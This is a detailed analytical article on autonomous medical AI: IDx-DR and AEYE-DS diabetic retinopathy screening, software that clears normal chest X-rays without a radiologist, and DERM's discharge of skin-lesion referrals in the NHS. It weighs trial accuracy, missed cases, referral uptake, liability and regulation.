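The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, attributes the 85% and 82.5% thresholds to "anticipated enrollment numbers and prespecified regulatory requirements". The standard therefore depended partly on how many patients the company expected to recruit. Neither the summary nor the paper derives the figures from the harm of a missed case or an unnecessary referral.

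### Patients without a usable result

Another 73 people completed the trial but were left out of the comparison, including 40 for whom the reading centre had no complete grade. When Abràmoff and colleagues assumed, as a worst case, that the software was wrong about all 40, sensitivity fell to 80.7% (76.7% to 84.2%). That is below 85% but still high enough to reject the null hypothesis.

The software rejected the photographs of the other 33 people, 10 of whom had more than mild disease. Counting those 10 as misses gives an observed sensitivity of 83%. But under the label, doctors should retest or refer anyone without a result. If all 33 went to a specialist, sensitivity would be 88%, and the false-alarm rate would rise from about 10% to 14%.

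### Why a miss rate near 13% was acceptable

Most of the cases the software missed were less severe. It caught 37 of the 38 people with sight-threatening disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form. Of the 25 people it missed, 24 had the lowest grade that counted as more than mild and no swelling of the macula visible in the photographs. Guidelines recommend more frequent checks for such patients rather than immediate treatment, so a referral would have brought them only a modest benefit.

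However, the figure of 37 out of 38 depends on the reference standard. When the reading centre also used the macular scans, it counted 51 sight-threatening cases, of which the software had caught 47. The scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 people. The software had flagged 16 of them, but the reading centre's experts had recognised the swelling in only six from the photographs alone.

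The FDA also reasoned that retinopathy progresses slowly, so later screenings give the software more chances to find it. But a patient missed one year will probably be missed the next year too, unless the disease has become easier to see. When staff photographed 24 people ten times each, the software gave 23 of them the same result every time. The chance of missing a patient twice is therefore probably higher than the 1.7% expected if each screening had an independent 13% chance of missing them. Because the disease progresses slowly, finding it at a later screening may still be good enough, provided the patient comes back.

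The agency's other safeguard was the yearly eye exam, which it expected patients to keep having. But Malvina Eydelman, the FDA official responsible for eye devices, said in Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* that about half of people with diabetes don't see their eye doctor every year. The yearly exam doesn't protect these patients, who are the ones the software was meant to reach.

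The FDA saw no significant risk in a false alarm, because everyone with diabetes should see a specialist yearly anyway. If false alarms do so little harm, the obvious policy is to refer everyone. In the trial, that would have caught the 25 missed cases but added 556 needless referrals, which is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a miss is at least 22 times as bad as a needless referral. Official advice already amounts to referring everyone, but fewer than half of patients follow it.

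### No care as the comparator

Specialists miss retinopathy as well. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same severity scale.

Of 100 people who have more than mild retinopathy and don't know it, the software would flag about 87 if it screened them all. If 50 of the 100 saw a specialist instead, the specialist would find about 37 cases at a detection rate of 73%, or about 17 at a rate of 33%.

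The software's exact accuracy matters little when this is the alternative. Among 1,000 people, 120 of them with the disease, the software would flag about 61 more cases than the better specialists would find, and raise about 82 false alarms. Even if specialists never raised a false alarm, the software would do less harm as long as a miss was at least 1.4 times as bad as a needless referral. Software that only just reached the null values of 75% and 77.5% would do less harm if a miss was more than about four times as bad. The best reply to the complaint that the 85% was negotiated is that almost any reasonable weighting of misses against needless referrals would have led to the same decision. This also means that a considerably worse program could have passed the same test.

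The calculation assumes that everyone gets screened and has usable photographs, that people with the disease are as likely as others to attend exams, and that the specialists in the older studies were typical. The first assumption is too optimistic. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (Rahmati, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compares primary care clinics run by Johns Hopkins Medicine. In 2021, 54.5% of patients at clinics with the software kept up with eye screening, compared with 40.3% at clinics without it. The clinics that got the software weren't chosen at random, so other differences could explain part of the gap. *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI* describes a trial that avoids this problem by randomly assigning patients to on-site software or the usual referral.

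### After the referral

The software's flag can protect a patient's sight only if the patient then sees a specialist. Patients flagged in a family doctor's office need another appointment for that, while those whose disease a specialist finds do not. If the software flags 87 people and ordinary care finds 37, more than 42% of those flagged must attend that appointment for the software to get more patients to a specialist than ordinary care does.

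| Programme | Follow-up period | Share who attended | Of 87 flagged, number seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young Americans, IDx-DR | 6 months | 64% | 56 |
| Rwanda, AI result given at once | 1 month | 51.5% | 45 |
| Tanzania, AI-supported screening | 8 weeks | 35.9% | 31 |
| Stanford, IDx-DR with human graders | 3 months | 35.5% | 31 |
| American remote screening without AI | 6 months | 32.3% | 28 |

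The American, Stanford and Rwandan figures for AI come from Rahmati and colleagues. The figure for young Americans is based on only 25 people who needed follow-up. The Tanzanian figure comes from a trial of 2,378 people reported in LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). The figure for remote screening comes from *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination*.

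Three of the five programmes fall short of 42%. The software may still be no worse than ordinary care in those places, because more patients may have attended later and local specialists may catch fewer than 73% of cases. If specialists catch only 33%, all five programmes do better than ordinary care. But the uncertainty about attendance is larger than the difference between a sensitivity of 80% and one of 90%, even though sensitivity is the figure regulators examine most closely.

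Giving patients a result on the spot also seems to make them more likely to attend referral appointments. In the Tanzanian trial, 18.2% of patients who needed a specialist saw one after standard screening, about half the share who did so after AI-supported screening. The Rwandan trial took 275 people whom the software had flagged and randomly assigned them to hear their result immediately or wait for a human grader. Of those who heard immediately, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. A clinician's second read would lose this advantage if it took several days. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* pooled six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to take up a referral after AI-assisted screening (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). It attributes the gain partly to changes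 in how clinics arranged referrals and encouraged patients to go, so a clinic that installs the software and changes nothing else should expect a smaller gain.

### Eye diseases the software doesn't look for

An eye specialist also checks for diseases other than retinopathy. In the pivotal trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software didn't refer six of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that two of those six had glaucoma. The software also didn't refer 13 of 26 people with deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration.

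The remote-screening programme in the United States suggests that the gap could be larger in practice. Among the patients it advised to see a specialist, 71% of those with gradable photographs had no diabetic retinopathy. The programme recorded suspected glaucoma in about 24% of exams. Software that tests only for retinopathy would have returned a negative result for many of the patients who were advised to see a specialist.

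Abràmoff and colleagues reply that there is good evidence for the value of detecting retinopathy early, but not for screening for glaucoma or macular degeneration. The label also warns that the software doesn't detect other diseases and that patients still need glaucoma checks. Someone who would otherwise have no exam loses nothing by using the software. But someone who stops seeing a specialist every year because of a reassuring result loses the wider exam, and the trial didn't measure how many people would do that.

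### Performance in a German hospital

*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) tested the software on 875 patients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg. Staff could not photograph 10.5% of them, and the software rejected the photographs of another 26.1%. It therefore gave a result for 63% of patients, compared with 96% in the American trial. Patients without a result were on average about 15 years older than those with one, and small pupils and cataracts were common obstacles.

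The hospital used no pupil-widening drops and didn't let staff retake photographs that the software had rejected. The American trial allowed both, so the comparison is biased against the software, though a busy clinic might well take the same shortcuts. If the hospital had referred everyone who had no result or a rating of moderate or severe, 54% of its patients would have gone to a specialist.

The European version of the software gives four grades of severity. Its grade was lower than the examining specialist's for 4.8% of the patients it could assess, and only two of those had severe disease. It was higher for 41%. Specialists may have missed disease in some of these patients, since direct examination did poorly in the older studies. But when specialists graded the same photographs, the software's grade was still higher for 43.6%. Hunfeld and colleagues conclude that a physician should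 continue to supervise the software, mainly because of the false positives.

### AEYE-DS and a different floor for the same decision

AEYE-DS, a newer competitor, makes the same decision from one photograph per eye and works with a handheld camera. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials with sensitivities of 92% to 93% and specificities of 89% to 94%. More than 99% of patients got a result, and about nine in ten needed no drops. Most of the researchers work for the manufacturer or its regulatory consultants. They criticise IDx-DR as too slow and too inaccurate for a family doctor's office, and cite research suggesting that the first two autonomous systems accounted for less than 0.1% of American screenings.

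The paper's title refers to more than 1,200 patients, but the three trials included only about 900 different people, because the second trial photographed 317 people from the first again with a different camera. In the first trial, the software missed four of the 57 people with more than mild disease. The trial's confidence interval for sensitivity, 83% to 97%, overlaps most of IDx-DR's. In the third trial, sensitivity was 90% rather than 93% when the reference standard included the macular scan, according to the FDA (2024).

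AEYE-DS had performance goals of 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity, whereas IDx-DR's endpoints were 85% and 82.5%. Among 1,000 people, 120 of whom have the disease, a program that just met AEYE-DS's goals would miss about four more cases than one that just met IDx-DR's endpoints, but would raise about 40 fewer false alarms. AEYE-DS's goals are therefore stricter only for someone who thinks a missed case is less than 11 times as bad as a needless referral. The two companies had to meet different minimums for the same decision, and nobody had to say how these harms should be weighed.

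The goals weren't strictly enforced either. According to Innolitics, a version of AEYE-DS that used two photographs per eye fell slightly short of the specificity goal, and the clearance document described this as posing no risk because sensitivity was high. But a specificity goal would be unnecessary if needless referrals carried no risk or cost.

### Who is liable for a missed case

The manufacturer of IDx-DR, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability by contract for the software's diagnostic errors. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026) calls this "innovative but exceptional", since most AI companies disclaim liability and leave it with physicians. The American Medical Association supports making developers of autonomous systems liable, according to Digital Diagnostics' *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations*.

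A contract between a manufacturer and a clinic doesn't change malpractice law. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, reports that American law still holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI, and that no federal statute assigns a share of responsibility to the system. A patient could therefore sue the doctor, who would then rely on the manufacturer's promise to pay. The FDA's device centre does not evaluate such contract liability warranties, according to the agency's clearance letter for AEYE-DS. Some malpractice insurers now limit their cover for AI to FDA-approved uses, according to Medical Economics (2025), so a clinic that used the software on patients outside its label might have no cover from its own insurer.

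Liability gives the manufacturer a financial reason to avoid misses even after the product has passed a negotiated sensitivity floor. But the manufacturer would pay only for misses that led to a successful claim. If the software overlooks a patient's moderate disease one year and finds it the next, the patient has probably lost too little to sue. The manufacturer also doesn't pay for needless referrals, so it has an incentive to set a low threshold and leave the false alarms to specialists. And if the software correctly flags a patient who then never sees a specialist and goes blind, the manufacturer has no diagnostic error to cover.

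## Chest X-rays: reporting the normal ones without a radiologist

Software for chest X-rays can report only the films it rates as very likely to be normal and leave the rest to a radiologist, whereas IDx-DR gives a result for every patient whose eye photographs are clear enough. The number of patients the X-ray software harms therefore depends heavily on how many films the hospital lets it clear.

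The idea is older than modern AI. In 1998, 20 years before IDx-DR, the FDA approved AutoPap, a machine that scanned cervical smears and ranked them by how likely they were to be abnormal. Laboratories could file up to the lowest-ranked quarter of slides as normal without anyone looking at them.

Chest X-rays are an obvious next candidate because they make up around 40% of diagnostic imaging (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*). The UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report.

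### How ChestLink works

The best-known program is ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit. In 2022 it became the first to get a European safety certificate for reporting chest X-rays autonomously. Sectra, the Swedish company that bought Oxipit in 2026, says on its product page *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* that ChestLink writes and signs off a normal report if it finds nothing abnormal on an adult's film. Otherwise, it sends the film to a radiologist and marks any of 75 kinds of finding on the image.

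Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* gives two reasons for automating only normal reports. Radiologists often disagree about subtle abnormalities, and they know the patient's history, whereas the program has only the image. Restricting the program to clearly normal films avoids most of the disagreement but doesn't supply the history. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A radiologist can recommend the scan in the report, but a program given only the film has no basis for doing so.

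### The 2023 Danish study

Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested ChestLink on chest X-rays of 1,529 adults from four Danish hospitals. Three specialist chest radiologists provided the reference standard. They judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal, including 617 with critical findings.

| | ChestLink | Radiologists' original reports |
|---|---|---|
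| Abnormal films caught | 1,090 of 1,100 (99.1%) | 779 of 1,078 (72.3%) |
| Critical films caught | 616 of 617 (99.8%) | 558 of 597 (93.5%) |

ChestLink caught so many abnormal films partly because it flagged nearly everything, including 309 of the 429 normal films. It correctly cleared the other 120, which were 7.8% of all films. It also cleared 10 abnormal films, only one of which was critical. That brought its coverage to 8.5%, and one in 13 of the films it cleared was abnormal. Coverage would be higher in clinics with healthier patients. Among outpatients, the software could have automated the reports on 11.6% of films, according to RSNA (2023), the North American radiology society.

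The 99.1% and 72.3% don't show that a hospital would find more disease if it adopted ChestLink. Radiologists would still read every flagged film and would probably still miss much of what they miss now. The marks on the image might help them, but this study didn't test that. If the marks made no difference, ChestLink could only add misses, at most 10 in this sample, though radiologists would have 130 fewer films to read.

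The radiologists' 72.3% would also have been higher under a looser definition of normal. Nash and colleagues explain that the study counted a film as normal only if it showed no abnormality, not even a long-standing change or a harmless variation in anatomy. A radiologist who saw an old, unimportant change and left it out of the report could therefore count as having missed it. When the same research group later treated minor findings as unremarkable, the radiologists' sensitivity was 87.2%.

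### Clearing more films

That later study, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, covered 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists classed 1,231 films (62.8%) as remarkable and 730 as unremarkable. The software was a rival program, Annalise Enterprise CXR, which the researchers adapted to give each film a probability of being remarkable. They could then move the cutoff and see what happened:

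| Sensitivity | Unremarkable films cleared | Remarkable films missed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | about 1 | 9% |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | about 12 | 18% |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | about 25 | 21% |

At 99.0% sensitivity, the AI system clears 165 more unremarkable films than at 99.9% and misses about 11 more remarkable ones, which is about 15 extra cleared films for each extra miss. At 98.0%, it clears only 41 more than at 99.0% and misses about 12 more, or about three extra cleared films for each extra miss.

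A false alarm here means a radiologist reads a film that didn't need reading. If a miss is worse than 15 such readings, the hospital should stay at 99.9%. It should go as low as 98.0% only if a miss is no worse than three.

Radiologists at Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands took three to four minutes per film before the hospital introduced ChestLink, according to Oxipit's *Transforming radiology workflows*. At that speed, moving to 99.0% saves about 50 minutes of a radiologist's time for each extra miss, and moving to 98.0% saves about 12. These figures are probably too high, because normal films take less time to read than abnormal ones. Few people would accept missing a tumour to save 12 minutes, but many would accept missing a finding that makes no difference to the patient's care.

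A Dutch study did sort the misses by importance. Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, ran a program called Lunit INSIGHT CXR3 on 1,670 films at two cutoffs:

| | Cautious cutoff | Manufacturer's default cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Films cleared | 314 | 753 |
| Normal | 254 | 442 |
| Clinically irrelevant finding | 45 | 202 |
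| Clinically relevant finding | 11 | 81 |
| Urgent finding | 4 | 28 |
| Critical finding | 0 | 0 |

With the default cutoff, the program cleared 439 more films but missed 24 more urgent findings, one for every 18 extra films cleared. The manufacturer had chosen this cutoff for detecting disease with a radiologist present, so it is unsuitable for a hospital that wants to clear films automatically.

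The four urgent misses at the cautious cutoff also varied in importance. One was a mass near the root of the lung, which a CT scan confirmed. Another was a nodule that earlier and later scans showed to be a harmless lymph node. The program scored each film for ten abnormalities, and Schalekamp and colleagues treated a film as normal if all ten scores were low. They suspect that the program missed the mass because none of the ten covered that part of the chest. A program of this kind can clear an abnormal film if it wasn't trained to find the disease that the film shows.

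### When almost everyone is healthy

Coverage can be far higher in mass screening, where most people have nothing wrong with them. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies, including one from India with just over a million films, of which only about 3,000 were abnormal. By the review's calculations, the software in the Indian study cleared 99.8% of the films and missed 1,011 of the abnormal ones, a third of them. Its accuracy was still 99.9%, and 99.9% of the films it cleared were normal, but abnormal films were so rare that clearing every film without looking at it would have been 99.7% accurate.

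The review gives an average coverage of 42.3%, but this figure mixes two measures. For the 2023 Danish study and the Dutch study, it uses the share of normal films that the software cleared (28% and 53%) rather than the share of all films (8.5% and 19%). A hospital that planned around the higher figures would have many more films left for its radiologists to read than it expected.

### As many misses, but worse ones

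In their 2024 study, Plesner and colleagues also set the software's cutoff so that it caught the same share of remarkable films as the radiologists' original reports, 87.2%. Both then missed 158 films. A chest radiologist graded how serious each miss was:

| Missed finding | Software | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |
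| Total | 158 | 158 |

The software missed nearly twice as many critical findings, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The differences in the other two rows could easily be due to chance.

HCPLive's *AI tool can rule out unremarkable pathology on chest x-ray* reports critical misses of 2.2% for the software and 1.1% for radiologists. Both figures are percentages of all 1,231 remarkable films. Critical misses made up a larger share of all misses, at 17% for the software and 9% for the radiologists.

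If a critical miss is ten times as bad as a clinically significant one and 100 times as bad as an insignificant one, the software's misses do 70% more harm than the radiologists' at the same sensitivity. These results from real patients show the same effect as the invented example of nurses and software that miss different numbers of strokes and infections.

According to HCPLive, Plesner's explanation is that radiologists interpret what they see in light of the patient's situation, which the software can't do. A radiologist who knows that a patient has sudden chest pain will look hard for a collapsed lung and may not mention a slightly curved spine. Plesner concludes that software must be more sensitive than radiologists to replace them without lowering the standard of care.

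In the study, the software's rate of critical misses was no higher than the radiologists' once its sensitivity reached 95.4%. At that level it would miss about 57 remarkable films, compared with the radiologists' 158. So this program had to make roughly a third as many misses overall to match the radiologists on critical ones. Another program might need a different margin, which a hospital could find out only by grading how serious that program's misses are.

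Nash and colleagues propose requiring autonomous software to be non-inferior to the reporting standards of Britain's Royal College of Radiologists. A test of overall sensitivity alone could pass software that missed twice as many critical findings. The test would therefore need a separate limit for critical misses, just as targets for skin-cancer software differ by disease.

### Larger British studies

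A British team in Birmingham tested this kind of software on far more films, but with a weaker reference standard. The team compared ChestLink with clinicians' original reports on 82,761 films, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. ChestLink cleared 9,821 films. It classified 426 films as normal that clinicians had reported as abnormal, and the team judged 15 of these disagreements clinically significant.

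Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a year-long silent trial at five NHS hospital sites, in which the software assessed new films as they came in but did not affect patients' care. The Annalise program classed 12,422 of 63,083 films as normal. Experts reviewed the cases where its result differed from the radiologist's and found 31 clinically significant misses. Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05% of all films. Among the films the software classed as normal, the rate is five times as high, or about one in 400.

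| Study | Films cleared | Serious misses | Rate among cleared films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 2023 | 130 | 1 critical | 1 in 130 |
| Netherlands, cautious cutoff | 314 | 4 urgent | 1 in 79 |
| Birmingham | 9,821 | 15 clinically significant | 1 in 655 |
| Five NHS sites | 12,422 | 31 clinically significant | 1 in 401 |

The British rates look much better, perhaps partly because of how the researchers looked for errors. In Denmark and the Netherlands, experts reread every film. In the British studies, experts concentrated on films where the software and the original report disagreed, so a tumour that both missed would count as a correct all-clear. The patients and the definitions of a serious miss also differed, and one or two more misses would change the Danish rate a lot, so the table can't show which program is safest.

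Judging software against the original reports can also make it look worse than it is. In Oxipit's interview *Dr. Aditya Kale*, the radiologist who led the Birmingham work said that the rate of disagreement fell from 4% to 1% after a consultant reviewed the films, so the consultant sided with the software in most of the disputed cases. Kale still thought that going straight to full-scale use "might be a step too far at this point" and wanted a silent trial first.

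### What a missed film costs, and what a cleared one saves

A British trial gives some idea of the harm from a missed lung cancer. The median time to diagnosis was 38 days when both the software and the radiologist flagged the X-ray and 177 days when both judged it normal, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*. The miss may not account for all of the 139-day difference, since a cancer too small to see on an X-ray may also cause fewer symptoms and so take longer to diagnose.

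The same trial casts doubt on supporters' expectation that autonomous reporting will get sick patients diagnosed faster by leaving radiologists fewer normal films to read. Software moved suspicious films to the front of the queue, but the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with it and 46 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients also had to wait for CT scans and appointments, and faster reading didn't shorten those waits. Clearing normal films would still save radiologists time, but that might not lead to earlier diagnoses.

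### Where it is legal, and where hospitals use it

UK rules don't allow an AI system to report chest X-rays on its own, however accurate it is. Every medical X-ray needs a clinical evaluation for which a trained person is responsible, and the government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017* states that software may support this evaluation but "cannot be used autonomously". Nash and colleagues want the regulations amended once the professions and regulators have agreed on safety thresholds. They also cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported the use of AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

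ChestLink's European certificate lets Oxipit sell it for autonomous use, but hospitals may still have to keep a doctor involved. A hospital in Leiden tested it on about 20,000 films and found it could clear 15–20% of them at 99.9% sensitivity. A physician still validates each result because, according to Oxipit, Dutch medical law and the European AI Act require it. The hospital is now studying how many more films it could clear at a slightly lower sensitivity. In Cyprus, the German Medical Institute chose Oxipit's software to draft reports in a "semiautonomous" arrangement, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *German Medical Institute selects Oxipit for chest x-ray AI*.

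The largest live test took place in Moscow, where software classed 54.8% of 575,549 screening films as normal. Vasilev and colleagues, several of whom also ran the test, report that costs fell by 43.7%. But they describe autonomous triage there as a proposed model, so the saving isn't evidence that patients received results no doctor had checked.

American regulators are considering a more limited tool, Aidoc's First Read, which writes preliminary drafts of chest X-ray reports. In June 2026 the FDA gave it a designation meant to speed up its review, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation doesn't permit Aidoc to sell the software.

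Europe has extended this approach to breast screening. In the earlier Swedish MASAI trial, a radiologist still read every scan. In September 2026, a program called Vara received a certificate to report normal breast scans without a radiologist, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026).

### Checking the software once radiologists stop reading

Once no radiologist reads the cleared films, a hospital can no longer find mistakes in the usual way, by comparing one reading with another. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared films, but the sample would have to be large. Suppose the five NHS sites checked a tenth of the films their software cleared in a year, or about 1,240. At the silent trial's rate, they would expect to find about three clinically significant misses. If the software's miss rate doubled,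 they would expect six, and chance could easily hide that difference. Checking every cleared film would reveal the change, but it would also cancel the saving in radiologists' work.

Vasilev and colleagues propose a cheaper check, in which the hospital clears a film only if two independent programs both classify it as normal. They calculate that this would preserve most of the financial saving, and they expect it to eliminate clinically significant errors. The expectation about errors is too optimistic unless the two programs fail on different films. Most of the misses in the NHS silent trial involved subtle or overlapping lesions, which a second program might well miss too.

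## Skin cancer referrals in the NHS: discharge without a dermatologist

The radiation rules that make a person responsible for every X-ray report don't apply to photographs of the skin. Some English hospitals already let DERM, a program from the London company Skin Analytics, discharge patients referred with suspected skin cancer. In March 2025, Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust announced that DERM was identifying harmless lesions there without a review by the dermatology team (*Chelsea and Westminster Hospital leads the way with world-first autonomous AI technology*, 2025). *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 25 NHS trusts in England used DERM by October 2026, and that the South East region had begun a three-year rollout to all 18 of its trusts.

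Dermatologists in the UK receive about 1.2 million referrals a year, and about 60% are urgent because a family doctor suspects cancer. Only 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer, according to *Committee discussion* from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and devices to adopt. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* reports that more than 650,000 people had an urgent referral in 2023–24, and that 120,000 of them didn't get a diagnosis or an all-clear within the standard 28 days.

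### How DERM sorts lesions

A photographer or healthcare assistant takes pictures of each lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscope, a magnifying lens for examining skin. DERM gives each lesion one of seven labels. Three are cancers: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma. Two are pre-cancers, one is an atypical mole and the last is benign. The hospital can discharge a patient if DERM labels all of their lesions benign. Otherwise a hospital dermatologist looks at the pictures and decides what to do.

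DERM labels each lesion with the most dangerous diagnosis whose threshold it crosses, even if another diagnosis is more likely. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, give the example of a lesion that is probably a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, but that DERM labels melanoma because it also crosses the melanoma threshold. DERM is applying the threshold rule from decision theory to each disease separately, which makes most of its melanoma labels wrong. In Birmingham, the newer version of the software labelled 540 lesions as melanoma, and 58 of them were melanomas.

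DERM can't assess lesions that are ulcerated, wider than 15 millimetres, hidden by hair or tattoos, under a nail, or on the palms, soles or genitals. About a quarter of patients therefore go straight to a dermatologist.

### Targets that differ by disease

Skin Analytics set the thresholds so that DERM would catch at least 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas, and at least 90% of basal cell carcinomas and pre-cancers. These targets allow DERM to miss basal cell carcinomas twice as often as melanomas. Melanoma causes about 90% of skin cancer deaths, while basal cell carcinoma rarely spreads, so it is right that melanoma has the higher target.

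The weighting is rough, though, because a sensitivity target doesn't specify how many needless referrals are acceptable to catch one more melanoma. The designers can stop at 95% whether catching the next melanoma would mean five more needless referrals or 500.

DERM's results have also not followed the order of the targets. In the company's data from 2020 to 2023, DERM caught 97% of all cancers but 95% of melanomas, according to NICE. Skin Analytics' *Over 260,000 patients assessed across the UK* reports that DERM has since caught 98% of 5,420 basal cell carcinomas, eight percentage points above the target. If a hospital had to limit referrals, missing a few more basal cell carcinomas to catch more melanomas would do less harm.

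Thomas and colleagues state the targets without deriving them. The 95% target is close to the 94.9% sensitivity that a large review estimated for teledermatology, in which dermatologists judge lesions from photographs, but this may be a coincidence.

NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a white paper by the consultancy Edge Health, based its benchmark on pooled studies of dermatologists who examined patients in person. When the dermatologists ruled out melanoma, they were right 98.9% of the time. The white paper proposed 99% as the standard for software and found that DERM reached 99.8% in patients with a similar prevalence of melanoma.

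That comparison is fair because the prevalence was similar, but 99% is a weak standard by itself. Suppose 30 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas, about the share in the study by Thomas and colleagues, and a program clears 80% of the other 970. The program could miss seven of the 30 melanomas (23%), and 99.1% of the lesions it cleared would still not be melanomas.

### Two hospitals and two versions

Thomas and colleagues, some of whom work for Skin Analytics, followed 14,500 patients at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk from July 2021 to October 2022. The hospitals switched to a new version of DERM in April 2022. These are the combined results for the 8,571 lesions with a final diagnosis:

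| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas labelled melanoma | 165 of 173 (95.4%) | 76 of 76 (100%) |
| Cancers labelled as a cancer | 871 of 902 (96.6%) | 246 of 248 (99.2%) |
| Cancers, pre-cancers and atypical moles referred | 1,983 of 2,117 (93.7%) | 895 of 1,018 (87.9%) |
| Benign lesions cleared | 1,561 of 3,227 (48.4%) | 1,609 of 2,209 (72.8%) |

The second version referred all 248 cancers, including two it labelled as pre-cancers, and cleared many more benign lesions than the first. Judged on cancer alone, it was better on both kinds of error, so there was no need to weigh missed cancers against unnecessary referrals. But it also cleared 123 of the 770 pre-cancers and atypical moles (16%). A missed pre-cancer usually does far less harm than a missed melanoma, so the second version was probably still an improvement.

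The AI detected all 58 melanomas in Birmingham, but with so few cases, the confidence interval for its sensitivity extended down to 93.8%, which is below the target.

Most benign lesions never had a biopsy, and a dermatologist's judgement was the reference standard. As in the British X-ray studies, the error count therefore leaves out any cancer that both the software and the dermatologist missed. To look for such cases, Thomas and colleagues checked whether any discharged patients had come back with cancer in the same lesion, and found none for either version of the software. This is only mildly reassuring, because patients discharged in the last months had little time to come back, and some may have gone elsewhere.

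### The dispute over missing results

Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in a commentary on *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, argued that the study didn't support using the software alone. They objected mainly that DERM left a quarter of the patients unassessed, for reasons the paper didn't break down, and that the study excluded lesions still awaiting a final diagnosis. Those lesions may have included many cancers. Between the first and second versions of the software, the share of patients with a recorded cancer fell from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk, though a change of software can't reduce how many patients have cancer.

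Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024) listed the exclusions in *Response*. The most common reasons were that a lesion was too large (786), open or ulcerated (693), or obscured by hair, tattoos or scars (588). All of these patients went to a dermatologist, so the software put none of them at risk. But because of the exclusions, DERM's miss rate applies only to lesions suitable for the software.

In their reply, Thomas and colleagues partly conceded the second objection. Biopsies and laboratory reports take time, so recent cancers were less likely to be in the data, and they accepted that "further missed cases of cancer may emerge". They noted that the first version's results were also strong and had no such gap in the data. But hospitals now want to rely on later versions, and the gap was large for the second version. The estimated sensitivity would be about right if delays affected caught and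 missed cancers equally, but too high if doctors were slower to biopsy lesions that the software had labelled benign, which seems plausible.

### What the second read found

Throughout the study, a consultant dermatologist working with Skin Analytics checked every discharge within 48 hours. The dermatologist saw the patient's clinical information as well as the smartphone pictures, and could refer the patient to the hospital.

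| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Discharges reviewed | 1,561 | 1,783 |
| Overturned | 583 (37%) | 734 (41%) |
| Overturned, then discharged by the hospital | 206 | 270 |
| Cancers found among overturned cases | 12 | 0 |

Reviewers overturned 36% to 49% of the AI's discharges, depending on the hospital and version. For each cancer they found with the first version, they checked 130 discharges and sent 49 patients to hospital. Some of the other patients they sent probably had pre-cancers or atypical moles that needed attention. But hospital dermatologists discharged more than a third of the overturned cases after looking at the pictures.

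The missing diagnoses also make the second version's count of zero missed cancers less certain. If it had missed cancers at the first version's rate, reviewers would have found about 14. Even if half of those diagnoses were still pending, about seven should have appeared. The second version therefore probably missed fewer cancers than the first, although it may have missed some. Thomas and colleagues concluded that hospitals could safely drop the second read.

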